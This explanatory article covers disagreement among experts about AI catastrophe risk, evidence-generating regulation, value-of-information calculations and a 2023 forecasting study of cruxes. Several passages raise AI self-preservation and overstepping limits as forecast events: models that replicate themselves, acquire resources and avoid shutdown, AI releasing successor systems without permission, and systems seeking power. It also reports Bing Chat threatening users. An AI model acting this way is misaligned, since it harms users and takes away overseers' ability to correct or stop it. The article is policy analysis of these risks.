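# Governance measures designed to resolve disagreements about AI risk

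## The disagreement about AI risk and the value of information

Experts disagree unusually widely about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some think there is a substantial chance that AI will destroy humanity within this century, while others with similar credentials put the chance close to zero. Governments have to set policy in the meantime, and researchers on opposite sides of the argument have proposed that they start with measures that produce evidence. A government can require companies to report accidents, disclose how much computing power they use, submit their models for testing, or release new systems to a small group first. Supporters hope that the results will show who is right, or at least make it clearer what to do, though a measure can achieve one without the other.

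In this debate, a *catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or very large-scale damage. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The *concerned* camp assigns a high probability to an AI catastrophe, while the *sceptical* camp assigns a very low one.

### How far apart the camps are

The Forecasting Research Institute measured the disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with training and a strong record in predicting world events) tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that forecasts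 varied far more than these medians show. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published chart. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the cutoffs for these two quarters differ by a factor of at least 100.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study with a still wider gap. Its "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and its "skeptics" put it at 0.1%, a ratio of 250. A study that sorts people into camps will find a bigger gap than one that samples a whole profession, so this ratio is a poor guide to how much two experts picked at random would disagree.

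People also give probabilities for different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming no additional safeguards, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Someone could accept every figure in the survey and still think an existential catastrophe absurd, because a $100 billion loss is far short of extinction. The figures are also averages across the panel, so they show little about how much the experts disagreed.

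*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two groups. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs", safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93.

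Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the safety literature. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue similar means, such as staying switched on. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better. But it could equally be that people who find the worry unconvincing see no reason to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot be used to determine which explanation is right. The sample is also limited. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

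The fullest statement of the sceptical camp's worldview is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods may arrive suddenly, but that turning them into products and getting organisations to change how they work takes decades, which leaves time to notice and fix problems. They now put more weight on AI's power to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will come to improve itself, but they still expect the pace of change to depend on how fast people and organisations adapt.

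The camps disagree about how AI systems will behave, how fast societies will absorb them, and how much to trust arguments about events that have not happened yet. Laboratory tests can provide evidence on the first question, but much less on the last.

### Making evidence a policy goal

Policymakers face what is usually called the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to a real danger. The dilemma is sharper for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, but they have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory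 studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities, which are the dangers the camps disagree about most.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, long after it was needed. The paper prints three unattributed statements and invites the reader to guess which concern AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI safety bill. The statements sound alike, which shows that the argument for waiting for evidence is open to abuse. It doesn't show that everyone who makes the argument is abusing it, since the evidence is sometimes weak.

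Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they explain how evidence comes to exist. Companies hold most of the relevant information and have reasons not to release it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because a court may later read the documents. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of those successes. A lack of evidence of danger is therefore weak reassurance when nobody is required to look for it.

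Their solution is to separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does with food. *Process* regulation limits how developers go about it, as a nutrition label requirement does. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules help reduce it. They list 15 process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, disclosure of computing resources, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had an incident-reporting requirement in force, though California has since written some of the listed measures into law.

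Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that this would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. Others complain that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later, and they reply that this will happen only if the information persuades people, which is what information is supposed to do. Both replies are convincing for paperwork, but less convincing for a rule that makes a company pass a test before it may release a model, or keep a system with a small group of users for six months. These rules produce evidence, but while they apply they also limit what the company can sell, and someone bears the cost of the lost sales.

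The two sides disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues single out a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. That standard would hardly apply to a requirement to file a report. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the article's programme is too vague to act on and that others could use its language to stall.

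Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the sceptical side of the disagreement, support evidence-seeking policy. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and to weigh the evidence each AI policy would yield alongside its benefits and risks. For example, a rule on whether companies may publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) also affects what can be learned about AI, which is easy to overlook. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study a model, while withholding them makes it easier to monitor what people use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor also want research on what criminals and hostile states actually do with AI, since the existing database of AI incidents draws on news reports and so reflects what the press finds interesting.

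Yet they do not expect any of this to produce agreement. They write that the camps are entrenched and differ in worldview and in what they count as good reasoning, and that data will probably not resolve these differences. They have since written a joint essay with some of their rivals. They also doubt that compromise would work, because some policies that reduce risk on one view increase it on the other. For example, wide access to powerful models spreads the means of defence if AI is a normal technology, but spreads the danger if it is not. Transparency, by contrast, helps in both cases.

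Other groups have made similar recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, asks policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the companies that build the most advanced models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a deliberately low bar by asking whether the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained study, which one can believe without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

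### What a piece of evidence is worth

It may seem odd to want evidence while doubting that it will bring anyone round. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, explains why it is reasonable. The *value of information* is the amount by which a decision is expected to turn out better if the decision-maker learns something first:

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of choosing after the result is in

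The expected loss from a choice is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Information has value for a decision under this definition only if some possible result would change the choice.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a new technology. Restricting it causes a loss of 10, whether or not it is dangerous. Leaving it alone causes no loss if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. If the probability that it is dangerous is *p*, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the regulator should restrict it whenever *p* is above 10%. That threshold is the loss from restriction divided by the loss from the harm.

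Two hypothetical regulators agree about the costs but disagree about the danger. One initially puts the probability that a technology is dangerous at 5% and leaves it alone, at an expected cost of 5. The other initially puts it at 30% and restricts the technology, at a cost of 10. Both then get access to a free test that detects 80% of real hazards and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe technologies.

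Of 1,000 such technologies, the first regulator thinks 50 are hazardous. The test would catch 40 of these and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 safe ones, so 40 of the 135 positive results would be real, or about 30%. That is above the threshold, so the regulator would now restrict technologies that test positive. The 865 negative results would include 10 missed hazards, about 1%. With 135 restrictions at 10 each and 10 missed hazards at 100 each, the total would be 2,350, or 2.35 per technology. The figure without the test was 5, so the test is worth 2.65 per technology. The same steps for the second regulator give the right-hand column.

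| | Regulator who starts at 5% | Regulator who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without the test | leave alone | restrict |
| Expected cost without the test | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of hazard after a positive result | 30% | 77% |
| Probability of hazard after a negative result | 1% | 9% |
| Choice after a positive result | restrict | restrict |
| Choice after a negative result | leave alone | leave alone |
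| Expected cost with the test | 2.35 | 9.1 |
| Value of the test | 2.65 | 0.9 |

Before the test the two regulators wanted different things. Afterwards they want the same thing, whatever the result. The policy dispute is over.

The test does not resolve the regulators' disagreement about the danger. Their estimates began 25 percentage points apart, and a positive result leaves them 48 points apart. A negative result brings them within 8 points, but mostly because both are then near zero, where there is little room to differ. Because the regulators read the test in the same way, any result multiplies their odds of a hazard (the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it is not) by the same factor. A positive result is eight times as likely from a real hazard as from a safe technology, so it multiplies both regulators' odds by eight and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. It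 takes several results to bring their estimates together. A second, independent positive would put them at 77% and 96%.

The test is also worth less to the more worried regulator. A negative result lets that regulator lift the restriction, but the remaining 9% chance of a hazard is only just under the threshold, so lifting it saves very little. If the test cost 2 to run, only the less worried regulator should pay for it.

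Settling a policy dispute and narrowing a disagreement are therefore different aims, and a measure that works well for one may work poorly for the other. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute scores the two aims separately in a later study.

The result is less encouraging if the regulators start as far apart as the actual camps, at 0.1% and 25%, with the same costs and the same test. After a negative result, the concerned regulator's estimate falls to 7% and both leave the technology alone. After a positive result, the concerned regulator's estimate rises to 73%, but the sceptic's reaches only 0.8%, far below the 10% threshold, so they still disagree about what to do. Neither result would change the sceptic's choice, so the test is worthless to the sceptic. To move someone from 0.1% to above 10%, a result would have to be at least 111 times as likely if the danger were real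 as if it were not. Few studies of AI provide evidence nearly that strong, though several independent ones together might.

Advocates of evidence-based AI policy, including Bommasani, tend to ask for evidence that is credible and actionable. The example makes both terms fairly precise. Evidence is actionable if some possible result would move someone across their threshold, and credible if both sides accept the test's error rates. If the regulator who starts at 5% suspects that the test gives false alarms half the time, a positive result raises that regulator's estimate only to 8%, and the dispute continues. This is a reason to argue about a test's reliability and settle what each result will trigger before running it, while nobody knows which side the result will favour.

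### Whether the probabilities mean anything

These calculations need a starting probability, and many sceptics reply that no probability of AI catastrophe is worth using. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify one. The first way is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to count. The second is to rely on theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. The last is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

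Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record at predicting events such as elections is almost no evidence about whether a forecaster's 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million. In it, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event. Another also knows the true probabilities but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates every danger less likely than that, some of them enormously. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

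They also object that multiplying such numbers by an enormous harm can justify nearly anything, even when the numbers are guesses. If the harm in the example were 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold for restriction would drop to 0.01%. Both camps would then restrict, including the sceptic at 0.1%, and the test could no longer change either one's choice. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

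A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, defended the practice in a reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable because others can track who has predicted AI progress well, and that people can also use scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree when it comes to near-term milestones, but the reply does not answer their point about very rare events.

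A stronger reply seems to be that a government that declines to use a probability still has to choose, and if it leaves the technology in the example alone, it acts as though the danger were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the two mistakes are not equal, because coercion needs a justification that restraint does not. But that is a claim about how bad each mistake is, so it changes the threshold without removing it.

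Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep numerical estimates but use more than one number for each. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, going by those sides. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six might. Lohn calls 1/6 the *Belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its *Plausibility*, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

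Applied to AI, an expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. Lohn shows that the two camps' forecasts, 250 times apart, could rest on an identical Belief:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Implied probability |
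|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These two people would agree that there is almost no evidence for a catastrophe, but differ over how much evidence there is against one and how much is unknown. If the camps looked like this, research into whether safeguards hold or how quickly institutions adapt would address their disagreement, while another alarming laboratory demonstration would not. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their Beliefs differ as well.

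The method has its own problems. Lohn combines the views of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, the joint Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that all will be well, the joint Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules is used. The same starting figures can therefore give results that differ tenfold, so the method does little to avoid arbitrariness. The new quantities also don't settle what to do. The concerned expert in the table has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, and a 10% threshold lies between them.

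Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers would at least show which kind of evidence a sceptic thinks we already have and a worried expert thinks is missing.

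## The 2023 forecasting study that measured what would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people from both camps what evidence would change their minds, and scored each answer by how much difference it would make. In the institute's 2022 tournament, four months of discussion had changed neither side's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The 2023 follow-up involved fewer people and asked more of them. It produced the forecasts of 25% and 0.1% that Lohn uses. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in full.

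### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work on a problem together, show they can state each other's views fairly, and agree in advance which findings would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics from its earlier tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts in a relevant field. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

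Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The groups were somewhat closer on the less extreme question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

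The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra work, including reading a series of essays on why advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

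By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%. The groups persuaded each other even less than these small shifts suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' average fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

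Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. This matters because the sceptics' own main argument has the same form: humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. One concerned participant explained that sceptics multiply the chances of each step towards extinction, while concerned people multiply the chances of each step towards survival. Each method makes the outcome it calculates look unlikely.

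Participants in other adversarial collaborations have rarely switched sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. The scholars were describing their own open-mindedness, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so these figures probably make the method look more effective than it is.

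Unlike the forecasters in the AI study, the scholars in those projects had designed research together and collected new data. The forecasters mostly talked, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. The tiny shifts in their forecasts therefore show that argument does not close the gap, but leave open whether new evidence would.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

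To find out what evidence might change minds, the researchers and participants looked for cruxes, which are events that would show by 2030 who was more likely to be right about 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas, in the calls and in forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. Every two weeks the researchers picked around 11 of the most promising, turned them into questions with a definite answer, and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, meant to take about ten minutes. This produced 33 questions. The researchers then wrote four more detailed questions based on the most promising flash topics, and participants spent about an hour on each. All 37 questions will have an answer by 2030, except one about economic growth up to 2070.

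For each question, participants gave two probabilities. Call the crux event C and an AI-caused existential catastrophe U. Participants estimated P(C), the chance that the event would happen, and P(U|C), the chance of catastrophe if it did. They had already given P(U), their overall forecast. Together these fix the chance of catastrophe if the event does not happen, so the researchers calculated it:

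P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

Some answers were inconsistent, and the researchers dropped 13 of them, about 2% of the total.

### The VOI score

The institute's VOI score measures how far the answer to a question should move one person's forecast. Unlike the value of information in decision theory, it counts any movement in belief, even one that would not change a decision. For each possible answer, the researchers compare the new forecast with the old one, and then weight the result by how likely the person thinks that answer is:

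VOI score = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a new forecast *q* and an old forecast *p*, using logarithms to base 10, it is:

D[q, p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. The forecast of catastrophe rises to 28% if that happens and must fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The divergence is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the score is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045.

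That number is meaningful only when compared with the score of the most informative possible question, which is whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The answer would move the forecast to 0% or 100%. For someone at 20%, that question would score 0.217. The example therefore scores 2.08% of the maximum, about the same as the concerned group's best questions. A question can score a low percentage and still change someone's mind noticeably.

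The maximum depends heavily on a person's initial forecast. It is 0.24 for someone at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain of the answer. That sceptic also can't coherently expect their forecast to move much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, it should already have been above 0.1%.

The percentages are therefore a better basis for comparing the camps than the raw scores. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw score for the move from 15% to 18% is still nearly nine times as large. The smaller move scores higher only after each score is divided by its maximum.

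### The VOD score

A question can be very informative to one person and still leave two people further apart. The institute's VOD score, short for "value of discrimination", therefore compares a pair's disagreement now with the disagreement that should remain once they know the answer:

VOD score = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

The researchers measure disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* as D[a, b] + D[b, a], which treats both people alike. To get the weight *w*, they combine the two people's estimates of how likely C is by multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability. A positive score marks a *convergent* crux, which should narrow the disagreement, and a negative score marks a *divergent* crux, which should widen it.

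In the report's illustration, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is coming, and she puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob puts both chances at 1%. If AGI arrived, both would put the chance of doom at 60%, and their disagreement would fall from 1.28 to zero. If it did not, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%, raising their disagreement to about 1.5. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise is an even chance. The expected disagreement is about 0.77, and the VOD score is 0.52.

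Alice and Bob would be an easy case for evidence-seeking policy, because they agree on what the arrival of AGI would imply about risk and disagree mostly about whether it will happen. Few of the real pairs had such a simple disagreement.

### What would bring the camps closer

The best convergent crux was whether METR (called ARC Evals at the time of the study), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The researchers asked this question in both flash and in-depth form. One version or the other was the most convergent question resolving by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up, about AI writing and releasing better AI without permission,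 came top for seven pairs.

The table compares this question with some of the others. Scores are percentages of the maximum. Each figure is a median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptical | VOI score: concerned / sceptical | VOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | +5.35% |
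| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 0.41% / 0.01% | +1.64% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 0.06% / 0% | +1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | +0.57% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 0% / 0% | −0.03% |
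| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |

For the evaluation question, the pair in the middle of the ranking was a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Blake thought evaluators were 15% likely to find the capabilities and Yael thought 31.5%, which gives a compromise estimate of 22%.

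Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the expected gap is 21.5 points, 5.35% less than before. They applied the percentage fall in their logarithmic measure to the original gap. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, answering the best question in the study should reduce the gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point.

Even that small improvement depends on Yael being partly wrong about the tests. Someone with consistent forecasts can't expect new information to move them in a particular direction. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, average 22.9%, which is the same as Yael's starting forecast. The gap shrinks on average only because the compromise gives weight to Blake's lower estimate. The effect is larger when a pair disagrees more about what evaluators will find. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the finding a 55%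 chance, while a sceptic called Flint gave it 1%. For them, answering the same question should remove 23% of the disagreement.

So tests are most likely to bring the camps together if they find nothing. If evaluators had not found these capabilities by 2030, the median concerned forecast would be 22.8%, because years of progress would have passed without a danger that many in this group expect. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the expected result.

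Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how much the sceptics would learn if the concerned group were right about the probability of each event. On that assumption, the evaluation question moves from eighth to second place among the sceptics' most informative questions, and its median raw score rises about 120-fold. The sceptics expect to learn little from the tests largely because they doubt the tests will find much.

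Participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One sceptic objected that a model might only barely have these abilities, that the question did not require it to harm anyone, and that a finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous behaviour in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one criterion was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers.

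### Why a testing law scored zero

One of the flash questions asked whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. Supporters of evidence-seeking policy want something close to this requirement, but the question scored zero for the median member of each group. This is probably because passing a testing law would provide little evidence about what AI can do, though the test results might provide a lot.

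A law requiring the tests could still make it more likely that someone runs them, runs them well and publishes the results, but the researchers did not ask how a law would affect the chance of a finding. They also did not ask separately about incident reporting, disclosure of computing power or staged release. The study helps to identify which facts matter to each camp, but it does not show which policy would best uncover them.

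The zero is also hard to interpret because most participants seem to have considered everything an event would imply, not just its direct effects. A testing law might make AI safer, but it might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for the government to act. Someone who thought these effects cancelled out would give the same forecast with or without the law, so the question would score zero even though they thought the law useful.

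Participants' behavior during the study also fits poorly with what they said about policy. Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of the political response to GPT-4, and one mentioned a growing chance of regulation in the EU and the US. Policy had changed their minds by making the future look safer, although it hadn't resolved any dispute about the technology.

Two other questions concerned a list of 12 ideas for US AI policy by Luke Muehlhauser, published by Open Philanthropy. In the flash round, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four would be in effect by 2030. In the in-depth round, the median sceptic gave a 50% chance that the government would have implemented at least five. At least five should have been less likely than at least four, unless events between the rounds had changed people's minds. The VOD scores also differed, at −7.10% for the flash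 question and +0.05% for the in-depth one. It would be unwise to rank policies by such numbers.

### Whom each side would believe

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question said that this result would not change their forecasts at all, and one explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

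This was also the most divergent question in the study. For the pair in the middle of its ranking, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33. The researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and the concerned participant would take that as a bad sign, while the sceptic would ignore the result either way.

Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of strong new evidence than that they were following their friends. If so, the question stands in for evidence that nobody could yet describe. Governments can't order such evidence directly, but they do choose who conducts and checks the tests. A panel of alignment researchers may convince one camp but not the other, which is a reason to involve people each side trusts.

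The groups' other top questions had little in common. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment, covering the state of the research and signs of misaligned behaviour, though a question about a declared war between major powers also ranked high. The sceptics wanted to know whether technologies capable of killing everyone were on the way, whether AI had swung an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer had shut down an expensive system because it sought power. Evidence on one group's main uncertainty would often do little to change the other group's views.

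Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The question of whether US economic growth would average 4% or more between 2023 and 2030 scored zero for the median member of both groups, partly because participants did not find such growth especially surprising or clearly connected to the risk. The question about AI solving a famous mathematics problem scored little higher.

Much faster economic growth mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but learning whether it would happen would not help resolve the disagreement. The question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. For the median concerned participant, it reached 8.93% of the maximum VOI score, more than any question with a 2030 deadline, but its VOD score was −5.34%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and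 four saw no effect. More precise economic data can't resolve that difference, because some participants took such growth as a sign that humans had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

### What evidence by 2030 cannot reach

The camps agree on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy, and the sceptics gave 30%.

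They differ greatly on when this would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. Testing AI models for a few years can address some of these points, but it can hardly show how societies will behave over centuries.

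The disagreement may also matter less for policy than for forecasting. One sceptic said that a 1% risk was a high risk. Another argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were "too damn high". People who think this way could support the same precautions even if their forecasts still differed. It is less clear whether they would accept the same sacrifices, and the study did not cover this.

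### How much weight the scores can bear

With 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers can change the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranking the questions again. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters beat each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order further down was mostly noise. Resampling can't correct for how the institute chose participants. It wanted people who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves well, so the results may not apply to AI experts in general.

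Quick forecasts were another problem. One question asked what participants would think if AI caused a major disaster and then an even larger one within three years. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37%, up from the original 25%. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, so the same events would have been mildly reassuring. Individual answers in that version still ranged from 6% to 90%.

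Nobody knows how good people are at this kind of forecasting. Most research on forecasting skill covers political events up to about two years ahead, and there is little evidence on how well people predict their own changes of mind. Respondents may also picture different events when they answer the same question. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a minor case that barely meets the definition. If they saw the same event, they might react alike, and the study would then make the two camps look further apart than they are.

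Each score also covers only one question. Participants never said what they would think if, within a few years, evaluators found dangerous capabilities, an AI interfered in an election and a developer had to destroy a system. Adding the separate scores would not answer this, because the events are probably related and the first might make the others less surprising. Even so, several pieces of evidence together could change minds far more than any one of them.

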